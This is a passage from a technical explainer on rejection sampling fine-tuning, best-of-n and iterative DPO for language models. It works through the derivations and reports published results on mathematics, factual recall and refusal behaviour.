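| n | KL by the formula (nats) | KL with four equally likely responses | Win rate against one ordinary sample, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
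| 4 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.33 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.39 | 98% |

The win rates are given by n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 samples, including the ordinary one, is equally likely to be the best. Beirami and colleagues show that this formula is also an upper bound. The KL formula is close when every response has a probability far below 1/n², as most long free-form answers do. It gives much too large a value for prompts like "What is the capital of France?", where one answer is far more likely than the rest.

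Best-of-n moves the policy less than a threshold does for the same improvement. Best-of-4 and a rule that keeps the top 53% of responses to a prompt both move the distribution 0.64 nats, but best-of-4 wins 80% of comparisons with an ordinary sample, while the threshold wins only 74%. However, a threshold can improve responses more for the same number of samples. Keeping the top quarter takes four draws per kept response on average, the same as best-of-4, and wins 87.5% of comparisons, but moves the distribution 1.39 nats.

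*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that, apart from a small correction for duplicates, best-of-n is also the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with reward log F and a KL penalty of weight β = 1/(n − 1). Here F is the response's percentile, written as a fraction. So β is 1/3 for n = 4 and 1/63 for n = 64. The reward rises fastest at low percentiles. Moving from the 10th to the 20th percentile adds 0.69, while moving from the 80th to the 90th adds 0.12. The main effect of best-of-n is therefore to avoid bad responses. It uses only the order of the scores, not how far apart they are.

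### Three rounds of best-of-4

Suppose each round of training matches its best-of-4 target exactly and the scorer never changes. If F is the cumulative distribution of the original policy's scores, the distribution after the first round is F⁴. The second round takes the best of four from that policy, which gives (F⁴)⁴ = F¹⁶, and the third gives F⁶⁴. Three rounds of best-of-4 therefore produce the same policy as one round of best-of-64, with 12 samples per prompt instead of 64. Sessa and colleagues show that M rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-nᴹ, and build their training method on this rule. By the formula, the first round moves the policy to a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the original, and the second and third rounds add more, 1.20 and 1.34 nats.

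With a verifier, by contrast, every response passes once the model has fit the filtered responses exactly, so a second round on the same prompts would change nothing. Further rounds help only because the first fit was incomplete or because training on some prompts has made others solvable.

Repeated best-of-n has no such stopping point. In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove that repeating it exactly converges to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In practice, this policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring responses. They also analyse a version that mixes some of the original reference model back in after every round, which converges to a compromise between a high win rate and staying close to the reference.

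Real training falls short of its target distribution, and the shortfall also compounds over rounds. Suppose that each round moves the policy only halfway, to an equal mixture of the old distribution and its best-of-4. After three rounds, the policy beats its starting point about 87% of the time, roughly what a single exact round of best-of-6 or best-of-7 would achieve. Three exact rounds of best-of-4 would bring that to 98%. In practice, SFT on selected samples does tend to fall short. When Sessa and colleagues trained a summarisation model towards its own best-of-8 distribution, the version that used only the SFT loss reached lower reward quantiles than versions that minimised the KL divergence in the opposite direction, with or without the SFT loss.

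Changing the scorer between rounds also breaks the equality, because the powers of F multiply only if F is the same function each time. In the extreme case, the second scorer's ranking is unrelated to the first's, so the second round doesn't improve the first score, and the policy's win rate on that score stays at 80% instead of rising to 94%. An updated reward model normally ranks most pairs the same way as its predecessor, so the loss is smaller. Some of that loss is deliberate, because the update should undo gains that came from the old model's mistakes. If the scorer stays fixed, the effect of its mistakes compounds fully with each round. For example, if the scorer wrongly ranks one kind of flawed response above everything else, and that kind initially appears once in a thousand samples, it would make up 6% of the output after three exact rounds.

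In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran repeated rounds of rejection sampling fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model, using a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness. They repeated the rounds because they found this far more sample-efficient than always drawing from the starting model. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. None of these abilities affected the score, so selection did not protect them. Averaging the model's weights from before and after training was one of the simplest remedies they compared, and it gave almost the best trade-off between reward and these abilities.

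### Why the success rate should rise

The verifier version has a guarantee that comes from expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here we observe that the answer was correct, and the hidden part is the response that led to it. The E-step finds π*, the conditioned distribution over responses that could have produced the correct answer, and the M-step fits the model to it. *BRiTE* (2025) traces the modern fine-tuning methods to a variant called rejection sampling EM, which does the E-step by drawing samples and discarding the failures.

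For a single prompt, the argument comes down to one inequality:

$$\ln p_{\text{new}} - \ln p_{\text{old}} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[\ln \pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the improvement in the SFT objective. If training raises the average log-probability of the old policy's correct responses by 0.1, the success rate must rise by a factor of at least e⁰·¹, or about 10%. However, this average covers all correct responses the old policy could give, and the developer has only a finite sample of them. A model can memorise the responses in that sample, which raises their log-probability without improving anything else.

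Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, used this derivation for their method, ReST-EM. They applied it to Google's PaLM 2 models, using 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. Training on the models' own correct solutions helped considerably more than training on human-written ones. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, which they attributed to possible overfitting on a small set of problems.

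Their method refined two others from the same year. ReST, by Gulcehre and colleagues, mixed human-written outputs with the model's own and fine-tuned in several steps on one batch of samples, raising the score threshold at each step. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) kept the best response to each prompt in a small batch, fine-tuned on those responses, and sampled the next batch from the updated model. They also proposed an optional penalty that lowered the scores, before ranking, of responses that had become much more probable than under the initial model.

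Both methods continued from the latest weights. Singh and colleagues instead restarted from the base model every round, as Zelikman and colleagues had done in *STaR*. Restarting gave about the same performance on the target task and much better performance on other tasks. It seems an easy way to protect against the kind of forgetting that Lin and colleagues observed.

### A policy gradient with only positive examples

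When a verifier scores each response 0 or 1, reinforcement learning is nearly the same as rejection sampling fine-tuning. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, samples a response, computes its SFT gradient, and multiplies that gradient by the reward. Wrong responses have a reward of zero, so they contribute nothing to the update, and the model is trained by SFT on the correct ones.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what each variant maximises. Keeping every correct response with equal weight gives REINFORCE, which maximises the average success rate p. Averaging over the correct responses to each prompt, so that every solved prompt counts equally, comes close to maximising the average of ln p, because

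$$\nabla \ln p = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ is correct}\big]$$

They also cover GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which compares each response's reward with the average for its group and divides by the group's standard deviation. It approximately maximises the arcsine of √p. The practical difference lies in how much each objective gains from a small rise in the success rate on an easy or a hard prompt:

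| Success rate | Every correct response counts equally (p) | Every solved prompt counts equally (ln p) | GRPO (2 arcsin √p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 25% | 1 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

A cap on responses per prompt therefore changes the objective the model learns to maximise, as well as the mix of the dataset. The weight can't reach 100 with few samples, because it can't exceed the number of responses drawn. With four samples it is 3.9. To obtain the full logarithm, the developer has to keep sampling each prompt until it has a fixed number of correct responses, which is the equal-quota rule that Tong and colleagues tested. Davis and Recht see no strong reason to prefer any of these objectives. With a single prompt, the objectives all rank policies identically, and a flexible enough model would reach the same optimum under each.

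The equivalence holds only for the first step after sampling, while the responses are still fully on-policy, but a typical round of SFT takes hundreds of steps. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually resample much more often and correct for changes in the policy between rounds of sampling.

### No push against wrong answers

Wrong responses contribute no gradient in rejection sampling fine-tuning. They lose probability only because probabilities sum to one and the correct responses gain. In a neural network, training on a correct response also makes similar text more likely. For example, training on "no, because 7 × 13 = 91" makes other responses that begin with "no, because" more likely, including some that give false reasons, and the data doesn't mark the word at which those responses go wrong.

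Penalising wrong answers does not change the expected direction of the first step. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own responses, so subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and replacing rewards of 1 and 0 with +1 and −1 only doubles it. Negative examples matter because samples are finite and because training takes many steps on each batch. If all four responses sampled for a prompt are correct, for example, GRPO makes no update, whereas rejection sampling fine-tuning still reinforces the four wordings that happened to be sampled, at the expense of other correct ones.

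### Comparisons on mathematics

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. They trained two models on about 860,000 mathematics problems, drawing four responses to each of 1,024 problems per iteration, and tuned every algorithm separately. Their plain version of rejection sampling fine-tuning follows RAFT. A second version, RAFT++, also trains only on correct responses, but it reweights them as the policy moves away from the one that generated them, and limits how much any one token's probability can affect the update. The scores are average accuracies over three mathematics benchmarks.

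| Method | Trains on wrong responses | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| DPO, repeated | Yes | 48.8% | – |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Most of the improvement does not require negative examples. On the Qwen model, plain rejection sampling fine-tuning beat repeated DPO by 3.5 points and roughly matched PPO. RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models. On Qwen, the gain from correcting for stale samples was larger than the gap between RAFT++ and GRPO.

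RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO at first. After about 100 iterations it slowed as its responses lost variety, and GRPO overtook it. Loosening the upper limit on how much probabilities could increase kept more variety and improved the later results.

Xiong and colleagues then tested separately what each part of GRPO adds to REINFORCE. Most of the benefit came from leaving out prompts on which all four responses were wrong. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation had very little effect. When every response is wrong, a reward of −1 lowers the probability of all four without indicating what should become more likely instead. Rejection sampling fine-tuning skips such prompts automatically, which may be why it did better than REINFORCE on the weaker Llama model, where they are more common.

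### Fifteen rounds on factual questions

The method did much worse in a study of factual recall. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without writing out any reasoning. They removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions, so any improvement had to come from better recall of what the model already knew. A larger model judged the answers.

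For rejection sampling fine-tuning, the current model answered each question five times. The researchers kept one correct answer at random, skipped questions with none, trained for one pass over the kept answers, and repeated this for up to 15 rounds, stopping early if validation accuracy had not improved for five. They used GRPO for reinforcement learning, also with five samples per question. These are averages over the three models:

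| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 24.8% | 20.5% | 4.4% |
| SFT on reference answers | 57.3% | 26.2% | 25.8% | 4.4% |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 59.5% | 29.7% | 24.9% | 4.4% |
| DPO | 57.5% | 25.5% | 21.2% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.2% | 39.1% | 27.1% | 4.3% |

Rejection sampling fine-tuning gained an average of 4.3 points on the first three benchmarks, compared with 10.1 for reinforcement learning. The repeated rounds were also unstable. On Natural Questions, the Llama model's accuracy peaked early and then collapsed.

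*Beyond Reasoning* attributes the gap to the missing negative examples. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the two methods also differed in how often they sampled new answers. GRPO updated the model after each batch of 128 questions, while rejection sampling fine-tuning used up to 10,000 questions before sampling new answers. In the mathematics experiments, where resampling was frequent, training on correct responses alone came close to GRPO. Outdated samples may therefore explain part of the gap, although negative examples could also affect fact recall and problem solving differently.

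The DPO result provides little evidence about DPO on a model's own outputs, because the chosen response was always the reference answer, the rejected one was the starting model's most frequent mistake, and the pairs never changed.

### What the model never samples

None of these methods can reinforce an answer that never appears. If p is zero, the conditioned distribution does not exist, and best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by at most n, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Davis and Recht stress that no refinement of the policy gradient removes this limit. Either the model or the developer has to be able to produce a correct answer. The SimpleQA result is consistent with this, as the models started at about 4% and no method improved them noticeably.

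However, a language model gives almost no text a probability of exactly zero, so the limit depends on how many samples are drawn. *Beyond Reasoning* sorted the training questions by how often the correct answer appeared in 128 samples from the starting model, and for about 18% of the questions it never appeared. Reinforcement learning on those questions alone still achieved 83% of the full gain, compared with 70% for an equally large set of moderately hard questions and 31% for easy ones. An answer's absence from 128 samples is weak evidence that the model cannot produce it, because an answer with a 1% chance of appearing in each sample would be missing from all 128 about 28% of the time.

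Reinforcement learning also didn't achieve its result by sampling more. It made 40 attempts per question, in eight passes of five answers each, while rejection sampling fine-tuning could make up to 75. Some of the sampled answers were rare, and training on them seems to have made correct answers to other questions more likely. On test questions where none of the 128 samples had contained the answer, the trained models were right 6% to 13% of the time.

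Even so, most of the improvement was in reliability. On Natural Questions, the trained models did as well with one or two attempts as the original models did with 16 or 32, and the gap between them was much smaller when both had 256 attempts.

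## What does DPO add when both responses come from the model?

Rejection sampling fine-tuning discards the responses that score badly. DPO trains on them too, pairing each with a better response to the same prompt. This lets a developer make a specific mistake less likely. However, the DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other, so training can make both less likely.

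### From the reward to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues began with the standard objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the policy should earn a high reward r while staying close to the reference model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The policy that maximises this is the one that RSO imitates by accepting and discarding samples:

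$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives the four responses about 91 equal probability, and their scores are again 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 and −1.2. At β = 1, the best policy produces A 76% of the time, B 17%, C 4% and D 3%. At β = 5, it produces A only 35% of the time.

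With four responses, Z is easy to compute. For a real language model it is a sum over every possible text, so nobody can use the formula directly. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z, which cancels. In the example at β = 1, A's log-ratio is ln(0.76/0.25), or 1.1, and D's is −2.1. The difference is 3.2, which equals the gap between their scores.

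The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in place of π* and fit it to the labelled pairs as one would fit a reward model. If ρ(y) stands for the log-ratio of response y under the current policy, the loss on a pair with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

The expression inside σ is the *margin*, β times the log-ratio difference that SeRA uses to select pairs. DPO training needs no separate reward model, but when the model writes both responses, the loop still needs a person or an automated scorer to decide which is better.

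The two objectives share a best policy, but *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* shows that many other policies also minimise the DPO loss. Any policy with the right probability ratios between the responses in the dataset does so, regardless of the probabilities it assigns to all other text.

### What one training step does

Writing m for the margin, the gradient of the loss on one pair is

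$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

A step therefore pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal weight, σ(−m), where m is the margin. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so the margin is 0, the weight is 0.5 and the loss is ln 2 (about 0.69). The weight falls to 0.33 at a margin of 0.7 and to 0.05 at a margin of 3. It moves closer to 1 for a pair that the policy has come to order wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

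β converts nats into margin. For the weight to fall to 0.05, the two log-ratios must differ by 30 nats at β = 0.1 but by only 6 at β = 0.5, which is why a larger β allows less movement. It is a weaker brake than the derivation suggests. In the derivation, raters sometimes disagree, and the best margin reproduces how often they do. A typical dataset contains each pair once with one label, and then a larger margin always gives a lower loss. In that case β slows the policy down, but the learning rate and the number of steps decide where it stops.

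### The same loss with opposite outcomes

Consider two ways for training to change the same pair at β = 0.1:

| | Chosen response, against the reference | Rejected response, against the reference | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response rises | +2 nats (7.4 times as likely) | −5 nats (148 times less likely) | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Chosen response falls | −3 nats (20 times less likely) | −10 nats (22,000 times less likely) | 0.7 | 0.40 |

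The lower row is the upper row with both probabilities divided by 148. Their ratio is the same, so the loss and the weight on the next step are also the same. The probability that the two responses lost has gone to other text, which may be better or worse than either response.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it *likelihood displacement* when the loss improves but the chosen responses become less likely on average. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good wordings. To see where it goes, they trained three models on a single prompt with one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 85% to 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, while "Maybe",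 "No" and "Never" became more likely.

They attribute this to how a model scores tokens. Its last layer holds a vector for every token, and a token's score is the product of that vector with the model's internal state. A DPO step moves the state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose each vector had just two entries, one for agreement and one for emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). If "No" is chosen and "Never" rejected, a step along the difference, (0.5, −1), changes the score of "No" by −0.5, "Never" by −1.75 and "Yes" by +0.5. The step raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but it also favours "Yes" over "No", because "Never" has a lower agreement entry than "No" and moving away from it therefore moves the state towards agreement.

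For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES, from the model's internal states. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The more similar the two responses in each pair were, the further the probability of the chosen responses fell, and in the least similar group it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

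The size of the dataset also matters. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality*, one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one, but one step on a whole dataset lowered the probability of many chosen responses. This happens only because responses share the network's parameters, so an update for one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones. Across thousands of pairs, these side effects can outweigh the intended change.

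### When training on refusals reduces refusals

On-policy pairs are especially prone to this because two samples from one model tend to be similar. Razin and colleagues tested the consequences on two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two replies and marked a refusal as better than a reply that complied, using a reward model to break ties. Both replies were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs.

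On the training prompts, DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The data did not reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant replies, had the same effect.

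Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores reversed the result, and refusals became more common than before training. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate dropped again when more pairs were kept. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant replies mostly had high similarity scores, so a developer could probably get much of the benefit by requiring one of each in every pair. Selecting pairs by reward-model score doesn't guarantee this, because one refusal can score well above another.

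### Adding a likelihood term

Another remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where |y_w| is the length of the chosen response in tokens. This separates the two rows of the table above. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and α = 1, the loss is now 0.05 higher in the row where that response falls.

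The likelihood term adds little at first. At a margin of 0.7, DPO raises the chosen response with weight 0.033 and lowers the rejected one with the same weight, while the likelihood term adds 0.01 to the upward push. By a margin of 3, the DPO weight has shrunk to 0.005, and the likelihood term, now the stronger of the two, keeps raising the chosen response.

In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that adding such a term prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. Pang and colleagues found a large benefit on mathematics. They started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and about 7,500 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. In each round they did the following:

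1. They sampled 30 solutions per problem from the current model.
2. They compared the final answers with the answer key, adding the human-written solution to the correct ones so that no problem lacked a correct solution.
3. They formed ten pairs per problem, each with one right and one wrong solution, and ended up with 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.
4. They trained the current model with β = 0.1 and α = 1, using that round's starting model as the reference.

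Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1% in the first round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Training once on twice as many pairs reached only 74.8%, so most of the second round's gain came from sampling the improved model. They repeated the method for three rounds on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on the competition problems of MATH. The other training methods in this table ran for a single round from the same starting model:

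| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| The same, after the last round | 81.6% | 86.7% | 20.8% |

On GSM8K, plain DPO steadily lowered the probability of the correct solutions, while the added term raised it. Running SFT on those solutions before plain DPO did not help, and accuracy was 60.3%. The term mattered much less on ARC, where plain DPO already did better than SFT.

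### What the rejected response teaches

In the GSM8K column, the combined loss imitates the same correct solutions as SFT, and also training against the rejected ones adds another 8 points. Pang and colleagues noticed that SFT on the correct solutions raised the probability of the wrong ones, which share much of their wording, by almost as much.

When two responses begin with the same words, DPO trains only on the tokens from the point where they diverge. Suppose the preferred response is "no, because 7 × 13 = 91" and the rejected one is "no, because 91 is divisible by 3". The words "no, because" have the same probability in both, so their gradients cancel exactly. The pair gives DPO more information than imitation gets, but the signal is still crude. If a wrong solution diverges from the right one in its first sentence, DPO lowers the probability of every later token, including those in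 correct steps.

Rejected responses also help when the policy rarely gives the best answers. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, built tasks where the reward depended only on length. When shorter was always better, the reference model rarely wrote good responses, and DPO did much better than SFT on the chosen responses alone. When the average length was best, the two did equally well. In a toy problem, best-of-n training closed most of its gap to a DPO-like method when it also penalised bad responses.

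DPO does not always have this advantage. In the mathematics comparison on Qwen2.5-Math described earlier, repeated DPO scored 3.5 points lower than plain rejection sampling fine-tuning, which uses only correct answers.

A model's own mistakes are useful as rejected responses because the model actually makes them. The DPO weight depends on how far a response's probability has moved from its value under the reference model, not on how likely the response is. If another model wrote the rejected response and the policy would produce it once in a billion samples, DPO still pushes it down at full weight. The policy can then reach a low loss by making that negligible probability even smaller, with no visible change in behaviour.

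### Does sampling from the current policy help?

In the original DPO recipe, the reference model generates both responses, so the pairs are on-policy when training starts and become less so as the model changes. When the data came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first ran SFT on the chosen responses to bring the reference model closer to the source of the data. Sampling the model's own responses once, before training, is still common. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent on about 21,000 pairs built from its own attempts at each task, to avoid the cost of sampling during training.

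There is a range of options between sampling one batch and sampling continuously. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes updating the response-generating model every s training steps, where s = 1 is fully online and a large s resembles separate rounds. More frequent updates need a scorer available throughout training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* mentions a less demanding compromise, which is to generate one batch from the current policy beforehand and mix it with existing off-policy pairs.

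Tajwar and colleagues provided some of the first controlled evidence that fresh samples help. On their length tasks, DPO learned faster and ended up better with new samples than with a fixed dataset, though both relied on the same original preferences. Again, this held only when the best responses were far from the reference model's usual ones. When the target was the average length, the source of the pairs hardly mattered.

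*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) suggests a theoretical reason why the gain can be large. A fixed dataset from the initial policy contains few examples of the responses that distinguish the best policy from slightly worse ones. In the worst case, a learner restricted to that dataset needs about k² times as many pairs to reduce its error by a factor of k. With fresh samples, each round moves the policy closer to the target and makes the next batch more informative, so the number of pairs needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes roughly 100 times as many pairs with the fixed dataset and twice as many with fresh samples.

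The proof assumes a simplified policy, labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and batches above a minimum size. That minimum grows as the initial policy's coverage of good responses gets worse, so a policy that hardly ever produces a good response needs a very large first batch. Kim and colleagues also prove that a mixed sampler using carefully designed off-policy data can remove this dependence and needs only two rounds.

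Experiments confirm that the starting model matters. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for one or two rounds. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many models, and the same reward model labelled both kinds of pair. These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers:

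| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 6% |
| Off-policy | 28% | 21% | 6% |
| On-policy | 34% | 14% | 4% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 28% | 24% | 6% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 41% | 33% | 5% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36% | 22% | 6% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 45% | 19% | 6% |

Llama-3, which had already been through extensive post-training, gained most from training on its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr, which had only been through SFT, did best with other models' responses in the first round and its own in the second. Phi-2, the smallest model, hardly improved whichever responses it trained on, and one round on its own responses made it worse.

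Sun and colleagues propose that alignment has two stages, in which a model first needs varied pairs to learn what the scorer prefers and later needs good pairs close to its own best responses. The Zephyr column fits this well, although three models and one benchmark cannot establish a general boundary between the stages. The refusal experiments also fit the proposal. When Razin and colleagues used pairs written by a diverse set of models and labelled by people, the chosen responses became more probable and the refusal rate did not drop.

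Even for a capable model, the benefit can be modest. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality* reports results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with its own best samples as the chosen responses. This model won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs, and a second round with fresh samples raised its win rate to 58.6%.

### Six rounds on one graphics card

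In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether repeated DPO could match reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained their model, DPO-VP, from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. In each of six rounds, they sampled solutions, paired correct with incorrect ones, and ran DPO with β = 0.1. They set the sampling temperature to 0.7 for the first three rounds, 1.0 for the next two and 1.2 for the last.

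The published scores are averages over five benchmarks. One of these, AMC23, has only 40 problems, so the last column gives the average of the other four.

| Model | Method | Average | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None | 32.0% | 30.6% |
| GRPO-Zero | GRPO | 43.7% | 40.9% |
| SimpleRL-Zero | PPO | 46.9% | 43.6% |
| PURE-VR | Reinforcement learning with credit for single steps | 47.7% | 44.6% |
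| SimpleRL-Zoo | PPO | 48.7% | 46.4% |
| DPO-VP | Repeated DPO | 48.2% | 43.4% |

DPO-VP clearly scored in the same range as the reinforcement learning models. Its place near the top depends on AMC23, where it solved 27 problems and SimpleRL-Zoo solved 23. On MATH500 it scored 74.8%, below all four reinforcement learning models.

The stronger result is that the run needed much less compute than SimpleRL-Zero. It took about a day on four graphics cards, or two to three days on one, while SimpleRL-Zero used 32 faster cards for a day and a half. Training took an hour per round, and sampling took more than twice that.

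Raising the temperature accounted for some of the gain. At a constant temperature of 0.7, the average was 44.5% after three rounds and 46.2% after six. With the higher temperatures, it reached 48.2%, then slipped to 47.6% in a seventh round. By the later rounds, the model reliably solved most training problems, and sampling at a higher temperature probably produced more mistakes for it to learn from. Pang and colleagues raised the temperature in later rounds for the same reason, but their number of pairs on ARC still fell from 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third.

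In the experiments by Tu and colleagues, as in those by Sun and colleagues, a good starting model was essential. One round of DPO on correct and incorrect pairs raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 56.7% to 63.0% on four mathematics benchmarks, but raised Llama 3.1 8B only from 25.4% to 25.7%. The Qwen model mostly became more reliable at problems it could already solve. On MATH500, its accuracy with a single answer rose by 10 points, while the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts stayed at about 88%. Tu and colleagues doubt that DPO explores enough to keep improving the model over long training runs.

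DPO-VP left out the likelihood term that Pang and colleagues had found crucial on GSM8K. The two studies differ in model, problems and sampling, so they don't show when the term is needed. A developer can find out with little extra effort by tracking the average log-probability of the chosen responses during training, and adding the term if that average falls while accuracy stalls.

### Keeping or refreshing the reference model

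From the second round on, the developer has to choose a reference model. Kim and colleagues keep the initial model as the reference in every round and update only the samples. Pang and colleagues use the model from the previous round.

Suppose that the reward stays fixed and every round reaches its ideal policy. If the developer keeps the initial reference model, the target is the same each time, and later rounds only approach it more accurately. If the developer refreshes it, each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(r/β) again. After t rounds the policy is

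$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the target of a single round with β divided by t. For the four responses about 91 at β = 1, A stays at 76% with a fixed reference model, however many rounds follow. With a refreshed one, it reaches 99% after three.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality* works this out for a simple model that predicts a number with some random spread. With refreshing, the prediction converges on the true value, and the variance shrinks by the same factor as the remaining error.

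The choice of reference model also changes which pairs influence training most. Refreshing it resets every margin to zero, so each new pair starts with a weight of 0.5, even if earlier rounds taught the policy to order it correctly. With a fixed reference model, a pair that already has a margin of 0.7 starts with a weight of 0.33, and training concentrates on pairs that the policy still gets wrong.

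A fixed reference model is safer when the scorer is a reward model with known flaws, because the KL penalty then applies to all movement from the initial model. When a reliable answer key does the scoring, moving far is less risky, and refreshing the reference model each round allows the policy to do so. Developers can raise β to keep refreshing from loosening the overall constraint. In the ideal case, three refreshed rounds at β = 0.3 have the same target as any number of rounds at β = 0.1 with the initial reference model.

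## In what order are the two methods applied, and does it matter?

Developers who use both methods usually fine-tune on selected samples first, then run DPO. The first stage makes good responses common enough to appear among the samples, and it produces the model that DPO uses as its reference. DPO then trains the model to distinguish good responses from nearly good ones, which imitation alone does poorly.

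### Why fine-tuning usually comes first

If training were exact, the order would often make no difference. Ideal fine-tuning on a verifier's selection removes the failing responses and rescales the rest, while ideal DPO reweights every response by e^(r/β). Either order gives the same product:

$$\pi_{\text{final}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi(y \mid x)\cdot \mathbf{1}[y \text{ passes}]\cdot e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

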